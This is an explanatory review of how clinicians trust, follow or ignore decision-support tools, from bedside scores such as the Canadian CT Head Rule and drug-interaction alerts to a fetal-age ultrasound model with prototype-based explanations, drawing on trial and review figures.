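# When clinicians ignore interpretable models or follow opaque ones

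## Interpretability, trust and reliance in clinical decision support

A clinical decision-support tool is a rule, score or computer model that gives a clinician a prediction or recommendation about a patient. Some fit on a pocket card, which a nurse can use to add up points for pulse, temperature and breathing rate and read off a level of risk. Others are neural networks, programs with many adjustable numbers that developers tune on past cases until the output matches the known answers. Nobody can follow a large network's arithmetic from scan to diagnosis. Clinicians sometimes disregard tools whose workings they can see, and they sometimes follow opaque ones without checking the output. Both contradict the expectation of designers, regulators and many clinicians that staff will trust and use a tool if they can see how it works and hold back if they cannot.

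Suppose a nurse is looking after a 74-year-old man with chronic lung disease at three in the morning. On the ward's score card, he gets two points for fast breathing, two for low oxygen and one for his pulse. The rule is to call the doctor on duty when a patient reaches five points. The nurse knows where every point came from, but she records the score and does not call.

A junior doctor with eleven patients waiting opens a chest X-ray. A commercial program has estimated a 3 per cent probability of a collapsed lung, but the company does not publish how the program calculates this. She glances at the image, closes it and sends the patient home.

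An observer would see what the nurse and the doctor did, but would not know what either of them thought of the tool or whether the tool was right.

### Interpretable models, opaque models and added explanations

A model is interpretable if a user can follow its own calculation, as with a points score or a short decision tree. It is opaque if the calculation is too complex to follow or its owner keeps it secret. A simple points score would be opaque if a company refused to publish the points.

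Developers often add a post-hoc explanation to an opaque model, using a separate procedure to explain the model's output after the fact. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Ahmad, Eckert and colleagues, 2018) describes a common procedure called LIME. It makes many slight changes to one patient's data, records how the model's output changes, and fits a small, readable model to the results. The clinician then reads the small model, but Ahmad and colleagues warn that it may not reflect how the opaque model works.

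Explanations of a model's output on medical images are usually heatmaps. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) calls the heatmap the prototypical explanation in clinical AI. One common method computes how sensitive the output is to each pixel and colours the image accordingly. The map shows where the model was sensitive but not what it detected there, as *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) points out. That paper also cites earlier work in which many heatmap methods produced images that did not depend on the underlying model.

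Adding a heatmap to a neural network therefore does not make it interpretable. If the junior doctor had seen a red patch over the left lung, she still could not have traced how the network got from that area to 3 per cent, or told whether it had responded to the edge of the lung, a rib or a tube.

Most experiments test only explanations added to an existing model. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) reviewed 82 studies with users in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, and found post-hoc methods in 51 and inherently interpretable models in 12. The imbalance is sharper in medical imaging. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) found 51 studies in which clinicians judged explanations. Of these, 37 used methods that score the importance of parts of the input,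 mostly as heatmaps, and 4 used models with the explanation built in. Results for heatmaps, good or bad, are therefore weak evidence about points scores.

Interpretability also depends on the reader. A regression equation is plain to a statistician but may mean nothing to a clinician, and a decision tree with 50 nodes can be read branch by branch, but nobody can keep the whole tree in mind. A readable calculation can also be unsound. Ahmad and colleagues retell a case in which researchers used regression models, which they could read, to sort pneumonia patients by their risk of dying in hospital. The models rated patients with asthma as lower risk. These patients were actually at higher risk, but they had survived because hospitals gave them faster and more intensive care. A doctor who took the pattern at face value and sent asthmatics home would have deprived them of that care.

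### Trust, reliance and whether the tool deserves them

Nicolson and colleagues, who ran an experiment on estimating fetal age from ultrasound images, treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, the extent to which the agent influences what the person does. Researchers measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by observing changes in diagnoses, orders or estimates. On this account, trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it.

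Whether a tool deserves trust or reliance depends on its accuracy. Developers establish accuracy by validation, testing the tool on patients whose data they did not use to build it. A good result in one hospital may not hold in another. Blackman and Veerapen cite the example of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed expert ophthalmologists during development but could not grade many of the photographs taken at a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor.

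What people say and do can differ within a single experiment. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a prototype that gave advice on shift plans, with and without explanations. In interviews, four participants linked the explanations to higher trust and a greater willingness to act on the advice. Eye-tracking showed that participants spent more time on the explanation and less on the shift plan itself. However, the explanations did not significantly change how many suggestions participants accepted, how confident they were or how they scored on the trust questionnaire. The interviews alone would have suggested that the explanations were successful, though the study tested shift planning rather than patient care.

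A clinician can ignore a tool that she trusts because she has no time to use it. Ahmad and colleagues describe health workers as generally overwhelmed, so a prediction and its explanation easily become one more piece of data in a crowded shift. The output may also give her nothing to act on. In their example, a model predicts a high risk of readmission and lists low albumin (a blood protein), a fast heart rate on arrival and a history of heart failure as the top factors. The clinician already knew all of this, and the model does not establish that raising the albumin would lower the risk. Fear of legal consequences could also keep her from using a model she believes is accurate. Some authors reviewed by Blackman and Veerapen argue that a physician who accepts an unexplained recommendation could not justify doing so in court if the patient came to harm.

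Clinicians may likewise follow a tool they have little trust in. The junior doctor had eleven people waiting and no time for a second look at the X-ray. A hospital may write an alert into its protocol, so that staff must order a blood test whatever they think of the alert. Another argument in the same review is that opaque tools could push physicians into "defensive medicine", where they follow the machine's recommendation to avoid being blamed for departing from it. Blackman and Veerapen reject the idea that clinicians are trapped like this. They compare an opaque tool to a clinical practice guideline, which a clinician weighs against the rest of the case and may overrule, and hold that ethics and law oblige her to stay critical. This dispute is about what clinicians may or should do, and the arguments do not measure how often fear of blame decides what they actually do.

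Clinicians' behaviour alone does not reliably show their reasons, even in real clinical practice. Many experiments in this field are vignette studies, in which clinicians judge written cases or images instead of treating patients. Ud Din and colleagues describe an exception, in which researchers introduced a highly accurate model with heatmaps into the daily work of 45 emergency physicians. The physicians did not change their diagnoses. They may have distrusted the model, or they may have already reached the same diagnoses themselves.

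### The explainability thesis

*Designing for Complementarity* (Rubegni, Ayoub and colleagues, 2024) gives the name "explainability thesis" to the assumption that explaining an opaque system leads clinicians to trust it, and that this trust makes the system acceptable to them as a decision-support tool. Either claim could be false even if the other is true.

European Union ethics guidelines, which Rubegni and colleagues quote, call transparency and explainability "crucial for building and maintaining users' trust in AI systems". In *Trust in AI*, Shen (2022) collects similar statements from Google, the American standards body NIST and an editorial in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, although he himself argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has a section headed "Explanations Foster Trust and Verifiability"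 and suggests that a diagnostic system should explain its findings, as radiologists do in their detailed reports. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2019) cites an earlier paper for the further claim that users will not use a model or prediction they do not trust.

An explanation may expose a fault in a model, in which case trust ought to fall. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) credits this point to Kästner and colleagues, who offered it as one reason why experiments disagree about whether explanations increase trust. In *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) accordingly set a more modest aim, which is for clinicians to trust a tool enough to feel comfortable using it but not so much that they defer to it when it is wrong. By that standard, an explanation that lowered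 trust in a bad recommendation would be a success.

There is some evidence that explanations increase clinicians' trust in a model. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians judged skin images first with a model's diagnoses and then with its explanations as well, and their trust scores rose by 17.5 per cent on average. Over both rounds, the scores averaged 7.55 when clinicians agreed with the model and 4.8 when they disagreed. Clinicians trusted predictions that the model displayed as uncertain almost exactly as much as those it displayed as confident (6.96 and 6.95).

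Pooled results are less encouraging. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies from many fields and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, which means that explainability accounts for roughly 4 per cent of the variation in trust. Of the 33 imaging studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review that measured clinicians' trust directly, 24 reported an increase. But about two thirds of all the studies in the review had ten clinicians or fewer, and the reviewers judged most of them to be at high risk of bias.

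### Measuring reliance

Over-reliance means following a tool when it is worse than the clinician's own judgement, and under-reliance means not following it when it is better. Appropriate reliance means following the tool when it is better and not when it is worse. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output in place of one's own checking. It leads to over-reliance whenever the tool is wrong and the clinician would have done better alone.

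For decisions that end in a number, researchers can calculate how far the advice moved someone. The measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a sonographer estimates the age of a fetus at 200 days, sees a tool's estimate of 220 and settles on 213. She has moved 13 of the 20 days between her estimate and the tool's, so the weight of advice is 13/20, or 0.65. A value of 0 means that she kept her first estimate, 0.5 that she split the difference, and 1 that she adopted the tool's estimate. Negative values mean that she moved away from the advice, and values above 1 that she went past it. The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the divisor is zero, and Nicolson and colleagues leave out cases in which the two nearly agree. The weight of advice measures reliance, because it records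 how far the estimate moved and not the attitude behind the change, although many authors report it as a measure of trust.

Whether a high weight on the advice is good depends on the fetus's true age. Nicolson and colleagues classify each case by whether the final estimate is closer to the advice than the first estimate was, and whether the advice was closer to the truth than the first estimate. If the fetus is 218 days old, the tool was off by 2 days and the sonographer's first estimate by 18, so her move to 213 counts as appropriate reliance. If the fetus is 203 days old, the tool was off by 17 days and her first estimate by 3, so the same move counts as over-reliance.

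This sorting can count a move toward the tool's estimate as over-reliance even when the move improves the final answer. At a true age of 209 days, the sonographer's first estimate was off by 9 days and the tool's by 11, so her move toward the tool is classed as over-reliance, although her final estimate was off by only 4 days. Nicolson and colleagues accept this. Their categories concern whether the tool's relative accuracy justified following it, and whether the final estimate improved is a separate result.

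Researchers have asked clinicians about trust far more often than they have tested what happens when the tool is wrong. Ud Din and colleagues found only six imaging studies that explicitly tested for safety or automation bias. Explanations helped in two, did harm in two, and had mixed or null results in the other two. In one of the studies where explanations did harm, clinicians followed the model 86 per cent of the time when it misclassified an image.

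### When following or ignoring a tool is right

The table classifies decisions by what the clinician can see and what she does, and each cell gives an example of a right decision and a wrong one.

| | Clinician follows the tool | Clinician does not follow the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model | Right: the nurse calls the doctor, and the man is getting worse. Wrong: a doctor sends an asthmatic with pneumonia home because a readable model rates asthma as low risk. | Right: the nurse does not call, and five points is normal for this man. Wrong: the nurse does not call, and he has a new infection. |
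| Opaque model | Right: the junior doctor accepts the 3 per cent, and the program is correct about a shadow she would have misread. Wrong: she accepts it, and the program has missed a collapse she would have seen. | Right: a clinic with poor lighting sets aside an eye-disease model that cannot cope with its photographs. Wrong: a clinic with good photographs sets aside the same model, though it is more accurate than the staff. |

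Every cell contains both outcomes because the rows and columns leave out accuracy. Whether clinicians should rely on a tool depends on how accurate it is compared with their own judgment, so a doctor in her first month may be right to rely on a mediocre program even if a chest radiologist would not be. This relative accuracy also varies from patient to patient, while validation gives an average over many people. A researcher who knows the true diagnoses can identify afterwards which patients the tool got wrong, but the clinician has to decide without knowing them.

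Here the nurse had an advantage over the junior doctor. She could see that four of the five points came from breathing and oxygen, which the patient's lung disease keeps abnormal even on good days, and she could compare tonight's readings with last night's. The doctor had a figure of 3 per cent and the X-ray, so she could check the program only by reading the image herself.

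## Bedside scoring rules and drug alerts that clinicians set aside

The nurse's score card is one of many rules that clinicians can work out by hand. Most such rules go unused after researchers derive them. *A prospective cluster-randomized trial to implement the Canadian CT Head Rule* (Stiell, Clement and colleagues, 2010) attributes this to a lack of further testing. The trial measured whether hospital doctors would act on a rule that had already been well tested.

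### The Canadian CT Head Rule

Some people who seem well after hitting their heads have bleeding inside the skull that needs surgery. A CT scan shows the bleeding, but more than 90 per cent of the scans doctors order for such patients show no important brain injury, and every scan costs money and exposes the patient to radiation.

The Canadian CT Head Rule is a checklist for deciding whom to scan. It covers people aged 16 or over who passed out, lost some memory or became disoriented after a blow to the head, and who score 13 to 15 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness on which 15 is normal. It does not cover people who take warfarin (a drug that slows clotting), have a bleeding disorder or have an obvious open skull fracture. Among the rest, a patient needs a scan only if at least one of these applies:

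- a coma score still below 15 two hours after the injury
- a suspected open or depressed skull fracture
- any sign of a fracture at the base of the skull, such as bruising around both eyes
- two or more episodes of vomiting
- age 65 or over
- loss of memory for more than 30 minutes before the impact
- a dangerous mechanism, which means a pedestrian hit by a motor vehicle, an occupant thrown out of one, or a fall from more than three feet or five stairs

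The first five findings indicate a high risk that the patient will need neurosurgery. The last two indicate a medium risk of an injury that shows on the scan.

Suppose a 34-year-old footballer clashes heads with another player and lies unconscious for ten seconds. She reaches hospital with a coma score of 14 because she is confused about the date. She vomits once, and she remembers the match up to the minute before the collision. Two hours after the injury her score is 15, and the doctor finds no sign of a fracture. None of the seven findings applies, so she does not need a scan, but the doctor can see that she would need one if she vomited again.

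Researchers derived the rule from 3,121 adults and validated it on 2,707 others. In the validation group, its sensitivity was 100 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 91 to 100), meaning that it flagged every patient with the kind of injury it is meant to detect. The results suggested that emergency departments could safely scan as few as 62.4 per cent of these patients.

For the trial, Stiell and colleagues paired 12 Canadian emergency departments by type of hospital and how often they scanned, then randomly chose one of each pair to introduce the rule. Doctors in those six departments agreed to order scans by the rule, and received articles, posters, pocket cards and a one-hour teaching session. Before the imaging department would do a scan, they had to tick the rule's criteria on the request or give a reason for overriding the rule. The other six departments carried on as before.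 The researchers compared a year before the change with a year after it, in 4,531 patients in total.

The proportion of patients scanned rose from 62.8 per cent in the first year to 76.2 per cent in the second in the departments with the rule, and from 67.5 to 74.1 per cent in the comparison departments. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). The rule identified all 88 important brain injuries among the 897 patients whose forms the researchers could interpret, and no department missed such an injury.

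Doctors openly went against the rule less often than these figures suggest. In the second year, the departments with the rule scanned 1,166 patients, and doctors ordered 141 scans that the rule did not call for. Without those, they would still have scanned about 67 per cent of their patients, more than in the year before. For another 257 scans, they did not complete the rule section of the form. Some of the increase may have been correct. Stiell and colleagues suggest that doctors may have begun to scan people they had previously missed, because the departments had started close to the estimated safe minimum and one had been scanning only 36 per cent of its patients. *Implementing evidence-based recommended practices for the management of patients*, the protocol of a later Australian trial, also notes that the low starting rate left little room for a fall.

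A second randomised trial, summarised in *Effectiveness of implementation strategies for increasing clinicians' use of five validated imaging decision rules* (2024), combined reminders about the rule with feedback to doctors on their own scanning. The scanning rate went from 41.5 to 39.8 per cent, again not a significant change. Morgenstern (2023), in *We should stop using the Canadian CT head rule*, concludes that emergency physicians should drop the rule because a rule's value lies in its effect on care rather than its accuracy. Stiell and colleagues still recommend it, especially in hospitals where a scan is hard to get or requires transferring the patient. The data are compatible with both positions, because the trials tested whether introducing the rule changes a department's habits. A single doctor who applies it to the footballer may still spare her a scan.

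Clinicians do follow some simple rules. The same researchers introduced the Canadian C-Spine Rule, which shows which patients with neck injuries need imaging, in the same hospitals at about the same time. They used nearly identical methods, and imaging fell substantially. Their earlier rules for ankles and knees had also cut imaging, and across these studies doctors complied with the protocol in 86 to 95 per cent of cases. The neck rule is as easy for a doctor to read as the head rule, so interpretability cannot explain the different results. Stiell and colleagues say the reason is unclear but suspect it has to do with the condition itself.

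### A risk estimate for chest pain

Lee, Pearson and Johnson (1995) gave doctors at an urban teaching hospital a ready-made risk estimate for each patient with acute chest pain and a recommendation on where to treat them. Unlike doctors in the head-injury trial, these doctors did not have to learn a rule or fill in a form. The estimates came from the Goldman protocol, a branching rule that uses nine clinical findings and two from the electrocardiogram. Nobody discussed the estimates with the doctors, who received them on flowsheets and stickers while assessing the patient in the emergency department, and again each day before the morning round if the patient stayed in hospital.

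The trial covered 1,921 patients in six 14-week cycles. Each cycle had five weeks with the estimates and five without, separated by two-week gaps. Doctors admitted 52 per cent of patients to hospital in the weeks with estimates and 51 per cent in the weeks without. In both periods, they sent 10 per cent to the coronary care unit and the average stay was 4.9 days. Average costs were $7,822 with the estimates and $7,955 without. Doctors did not treat even the low-risk patients differently, although a risk estimate might have kept them out of hospital. Lee and colleagues concluded that information alone, without direct human contact, did not affect care at this hospital.

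Learning about a tool may also improve doctors' decisions even when they don't consult it. In a smaller trial, reported in *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?*, Green and Mehr (1997) gave junior doctors at a 100-bed rural hospital an instrument consisting of cards with probability charts for heart disease, and took the cards away on alternate weeks. The trial failed because the doctors had already improved before it began. At least six months earlier, someone had described the instrument at a departmental conference, and the odds that a patient would go to the coronary care unit had then dropped to about a sixth of their earlier level. During the trial, the doctors sorted patients as accurately as the instrument did at its best, whether or not they consulted the cards. Green and Mehr suggest that learning about the instrument had drawn the doctors' attention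 to the right clinical facts.

Doctors can memorise an interpretable rule and stop consulting the card, and a researcher who counts consultations will record that as non-use. If doctors in the chest-pain trial learned the rule this way, they would have carried it from one five-week period into the next, and the intervention and control weeks would have looked alike. Lee and colleagues' comparison cannot rule this out.

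### Drug-interaction alerts

When a doctor orders two drugs that a hospital's database lists as dangerous together, the prescribing software shows an alert that names the pair and usually the danger. If a doctor orders ibuprofen for a patient on warfarin, for example, the alert may warn of bleeding. The software finds these pairs by looking them up in a table. The doctor can cancel the order, change it, or override the alert.

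Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode drug safety alerts in 49 to 96 per cent of cases. Alerts about serious overdoses were an exception, and clinicians overrode about a quarter of them.

Override rates have stayed high. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that has not yet passed peer review, reports a pooled override rate of 79.8 per cent for drug-interaction alerts, with single studies ranging from 55.4 to 95.7 per cent. The pooled rate is an average over many years and systems, including older studies. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022) describes a teaching hospital where prescribers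 overrode 88.2 per cent of the 38,409 "very severe" alerts between 2019 and 2021.

An override is an error only if the alert was right for that patient. Researchers check this by having pharmacists or physicians read the charts afterwards and judge each override. Edrees, Amato and colleagues (2020), in *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, did this at an academic health centre with a new record system, where clinicians had overridden 95.7 per cent of 16,011 alerts. The reviewers examined all 193 overrides of the most severe alerts and judged 0.5 per cent of them appropriate. In a sample of 371 other overrides, they judged 68.7 per cent appropriate.

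Edrees and colleagues report that 45.4 per cent of the overrides in their sample were appropriate, but the most severe alerts made up a third of that sample and only about 1 per cent of all overrides. Weighting by how often each kind occurred raises the figure to roughly 68 per cent. Among patients who received the drug, 9.4 per cent suffered an adverse drug event after an inappropriate override, compared with 4.3 per cent after an appropriate one.

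Other reviewers have reached very different figures. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 0 to 95 per cent for drug interactions and from 63.4 to 100 per cent for drug allergies. Reviewers within a study agreed closely, but each study used its own criteria, so some of the spread probably comes from the reviewers rather than the prescribers. At the teaching hospital with the 88.2 per cent rate, pharmacists made a recommendation in only 3.2 per cent of the overrides they reviewed, which suggests they found little to object to in the others.

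It is also unclear how much patients would benefit if doctors followed alerts more often. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025) pooled eight studies with 43,413 patients in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*. The alerts changed prescribing modestly, but the fall in harmful interactions was small and could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.86, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34). *Making Healthcare Safer IV* reports moderately strong evidence that medication-related decision support as a whole reduces medication errors, but that category is much wider than interaction alerts.

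### Why clinicians set plain tools aside

Clinicians may already know the information a tool provides. The junior doctors at the rural hospital had learned the chest-pain instrument before they received the cards, and a specialist may have prescribed a flagged pair of drugs hundreds of times. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008), in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, found that such alerts were hard to switch off safely across a whole hospital, because physicians differ in what they know about drugs and wards differ in how they monitor patients. A fuller explanation would help newcomers but add reading for specialists who already know the interaction.

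Some tools give clinicians nothing to do. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025) reports a survey in which one of the three most disliked alerts warned only that a drug was powerful. The hospital later removed it. Often, the sensible response to an alert comes later. In *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) found that many of the override reasons offered to prescribers commit them to a future step, such as a blood test or a lower dose. Prescribers then have to remember to order it separately, so Wright and colleagues recommend letting them order it from within the alert.

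One system takes this approach with a machine-learning model, whose calculation is harder to follow than a lookup table. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) describes alerts that propose a specific correction, and clinicians accepted 56.55 per cent of them. That is well above the usual rate for rule-based alerts, but the study had no comparison group. Clinicians could also accept some alerts by adding a missing diagnosis to the record, which takes less thought than changing a treatment. Proposing an action does not always change decisions, as doctors in Lee and colleagues' study received a recommendation with each risk estimate and their decisions stayed the same.

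There is more evidence that clinicians override alerts because of interruption. Alert fatigue occurs when alerts take up so much of a clinician's time and attention that she ignores the important ones along with the rest. In their 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues named it as the most important reason for overriding. They cite one study in which override rates rose from about 50 to 75 per cent over five years, and another in which 22 per cent of general practitioners admitted to overriding drug interaction alerts without checking them. However, they did not find higher override rates where a larger share of orders triggered alerts, though they had few studies to compare. O'Sullivan and colleagues add that researchers still lack a standard definition of alert fatigue, so a high override rate by itself does not show that clinicians are tired of alerts.

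The timing of alerts matters as well as their number. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a prompt to check a new patient's home medicines that appears when a physician opens the list before the pharmacist has finished with it. The physician can understand the prompt but have no use for it yet. After closing many such alerts, she may start to close them out of habit, as *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns. Adding an explanation would not help a physician who no longer reads alerts, and physicians in the studies that van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed already complained that alerts were too long.

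A simple rule also leaves out facts that the clinician can see. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers alerts for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of common painkillers such as ibuprofen. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts. They overrode 60 per cent of the alerts for patients who had taken a drug of this kind before and, by subtraction, only 37 of the other 949, or about 4 per cent. These groups probably differed in other ways too, but the gap is very large. If a patient has already tolerated the drug, the doctor has evidence that a genetic rule does not use. That evidence does not prove that the drug is safe to continue, so some of these overrides may have been mistakes.

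Teaching-hospital staff had the same problem with alerts that did not account for the QTc interval, an electrocardiogram measurement relevant to the risk of some drug combinations. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025) likewise found that most alerts in a German system were correct in content, but many were irrelevant to the patient. As with the nurse and the score card, interpretability helps clinicians see what an alert left out, so their overrides will be better justified but no less frequent. For clinicians to accept more alerts, the hospital would have to build the missing facts into the rules.

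Doctors may also resent a tool that limits their freedom to decide, or they may have what psychologists call algorithm aversion, a general reluctance to take advice from an algorithm, even one that does better than a person. The evidence for either among these clinicians is thin. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) starts from the assumption that clinicians' responses depend partly on how much control they have over an alert. According to *Adherence to the Canadian CT Head Rule*, 97 per cent of Canadian emergency physicians surveyed before the rule existed said they would consider using such a rule. A general aversion to rules would also have held back the neck rule in the same hospitals.

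Clinicians' freedom to refuse makes a large difference to what they do. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports on a hospital that sorts its alerts into three levels. Reminders stopped 0.99 per cent of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2 per cent and mandatory alerts stopped 96.9 per cent. The levels dealt with different kinds of fault, so how forceful the alerts were may not explain the whole difference. In the head-injury trial, many physicians said they could easily get round the rule without consequences. Seeing the reasons for a rule might make a doctor more willing to accept the limits it sets, but neither study tested that.

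Fear of blame is the hardest of these explanations to assess. Stiell and colleagues do not list lawsuits among the barriers doctors named. The closest barriers they report are that some doctors regarded a CT scan as the local standard of care and that some wanted a record of even trivial injuries. Patients and their families also expected scans.

The doctor's caution is partly justified. The rule caught every important injury in the trial, but the confidence interval for its sensitivity went down to 96 per cent. About 6 per cent of patients had such an injury, so at that sensitivity the rule would miss an injury in roughly one in 400 patients. A doctor who sends that patient home may be held responsible, while few people will question an unnecessary scan. She could cite the seven criteria in her defence, but more detail about them would not make the rule safer or change who is held responsible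 for a missed bleed.

Clearer wording could correct simple misunderstandings. In the alert studies that van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed, some physicians did not understand the clinical consequences of an interaction, and the reviewers recommend that every alert show its justification. Doctors interpreted the CT Head Rule correctly in only 82.5 per cent of cases, although it was printed on the form in front of them. Stiell and colleagues counted 71 patients for whom a doctor had ticked "dangerous mechanism" although the accident did not meet the definition, and 27 for whom a doctor had missed a mechanism that did. Better wording might have prevented some of the 71 errors, but patients who met another criterion would have needed the scan anyway.

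## A fetal ultrasound model whose explanations did not raise trust

Doctors could read the head-injury rule and the drug alerts directly, but developers have to supply explanations for a neural network. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026) reports that 79 per cent of surveyed acute-care staff agreed that understanding how AI produces its outputs increases trust. Nicolson and colleagues tested a model that estimates the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image. They also expected that explanations would raise trust and that clinicians would then rely on the model more and make better estimates.

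### How the model compares scans

Sonographers usually estimate gestational age, or how far a pregnancy has advanced, by comparing fetal measurements, such as head circumference, with a growth chart. The model instead classifies an ultrasound image by comparing parts of it with prototypes, which are stored parts of images from its training data. Nicolson and colleagues adapted it from an existing prototype model called ProtoPNet.

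The model divides the period from 13 to 42 weeks into 13 ranges, most about two weeks long, and has 65 prototypes. For a new scan, it calculates how closely some part of the image resembles each prototype. For each range, it then multiplies each similarity by a weight that depends on the range and adds up the results. The range with the highest total is the model's estimate.

Suppose only two prototypes mattered, and a new scan had a similarity of 0.9 to the first and 0.5 to the second. If their weights for 28 to 30 weeks were 2 and 1, the total would be 0.9 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.3. If their weights for 30 to 32 weeks were 1 and 1.5, the total would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.65. The model would choose 28 to 30 weeks.

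A clinician could not take in 65 comparisons for every scan, so Nicolson and colleagues removed the smallest weights and trained the model further. On average, four prototypes then accounted for 80 per cent of the calculation, up from 42 per cent. The explanation showed training images with the matching areas marked by heatmaps and boxes. The instructions told clinicians to read the explanation as "this looks like that".

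These comparisons are part of the model's own calculation, unlike a post-hoc explanation. The model is still only partly interpretable, because a neural network calculates the similarities. A clinician can follow the weighted sum but cannot see why the network rates two patches of skull as alike.

### Ten clinicians and 65 scans

Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar working in the United Kingdom took part online. Seven of the ten scanned fetuses every day. They estimated fetal age from 65 head images in each of three stages, with at least a day between stages. In the first stage they saw only the image, in the second they also saw the model's age range, and in the third they also saw its explanation. They rated their confidence in each estimate, and after the second and third stages they answered questions about their trust in the model.

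| | Image only | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Estimates within the model's age range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence in own estimate (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| "I distrust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 2.50 | 3.10 |

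The prediction made the clinicians much more accurate (p = 0.008). Adding the explanation improved accuracy by a further 1.4 days, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6). The ten clinicians' individual changes give a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse, so the explanations may have helped noticeably or made the clinicians slightly less accurate.

The model alone was off by an average of 9.4 days, so the clinicians as a group would have been more accurate, on average, if they had copied it every time. Its errors varied a great deal from scan to scan, though, and someone who could recognise its worst estimates might have done better than the model.

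With explanations, clinicians gave the model too little weight about twice as often as they gave it too much. Nicolson and colleagues put it at more than twice, although the average ratio they report works out at about 1.9 if they used natural logarithms. Without explanations the ratio was similar, at about 1.8, but the difference between under-reliance and over-reliance was not statistically significant. The usual worry about opaque models is the reverse, that clinicians will follow them too readily.

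Trust ratings moved in the opposite direction from what Nicolson and colleagues expected, but neither the change in trust (p = 0.45) nor the change in distrust (p = 0.084) was statistically significant. The results therefore do not establish that the explanations lowered trust. The clinicians' confidence in their own estimates did rise at each stage, by a small but statistically significant amount. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may just have felt more confident the third time round.

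Individual clinicians reacted very differently. Errors fell for six and rose for four. One clinician agreed with the model on 49 per cent of images in the second stage and 98 per cent in the third. Their average error fell by 7.1 days, and they wrote that seeing which area the model used had improved their trust and understanding. Another clinician's error fell by the same amount, though they agreed with the model on only 37 per cent of images.

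A third clinician's agreement with the model fell from 97 per cent to 69 per cent, and their average error rose by 4.4 days. The explanations had made this clinician "lose interest in what the algorithm thought", so much that they stopped revealing its predictions. Two others agreed with the model on every image in both stages. One of them wrote that proof of the algorithm's accuracy was the only explanation needed.

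Clinicians who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to improve more (r = −0.74 between the rating and the change in error). Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit, but a study of ten people could have detected only a very strong pattern.

These changes are harder to interpret because everyone saw the explanations last, after two rounds of the same task. Practice may have improved their estimates, or boredom may have made them worse. A second group that repeated the prediction stage without explanations would have shown how much people's responses change with repetition alone.

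The task was also unfamiliar. Sonographers know fetal anatomy well, but nobody trains them to judge age by eye, and Nicolson and colleagues say there are no experts at it. The researchers had thought this would make clinicians more willing to defer to the model, and were surprised that clinicians did not defer more often. A radiologist reading a familiar kind of X-ray may have better grounds for overruling a model, so the amount of under-reliance in this study may not carry over to ordinary diagnosis. None of the participants had used heatmaps to analyse images before, and months of use might have changed their reactions.

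### Explanations that do not match clinical reasoning

Nicolson and colleagues suspect that some clinicians trusted the model less because its explanations did not match how they estimate age themselves. Several comments fit this idea. One clinician found that the boxes sometimes marked the back of the head and sometimes the forehead, while the new scan showed the head in a different position. The same clinician thought some marks fell on a part of the skull with too much interference for anyone to analyse by eye, though perhaps the algorithm could.

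Another clinician could not understand why some explanations related to pregnancies at completely different stages. This may have happened because Nicolson and colleagues had allowed each prototype to count towards several age ranges, assuming that a feature useful at one age would be useful at others. A sonographer who expects a 30-week fetus to look like another 30-week fetus could easily think that a comparison with a fetus of a very different age was a mistake.

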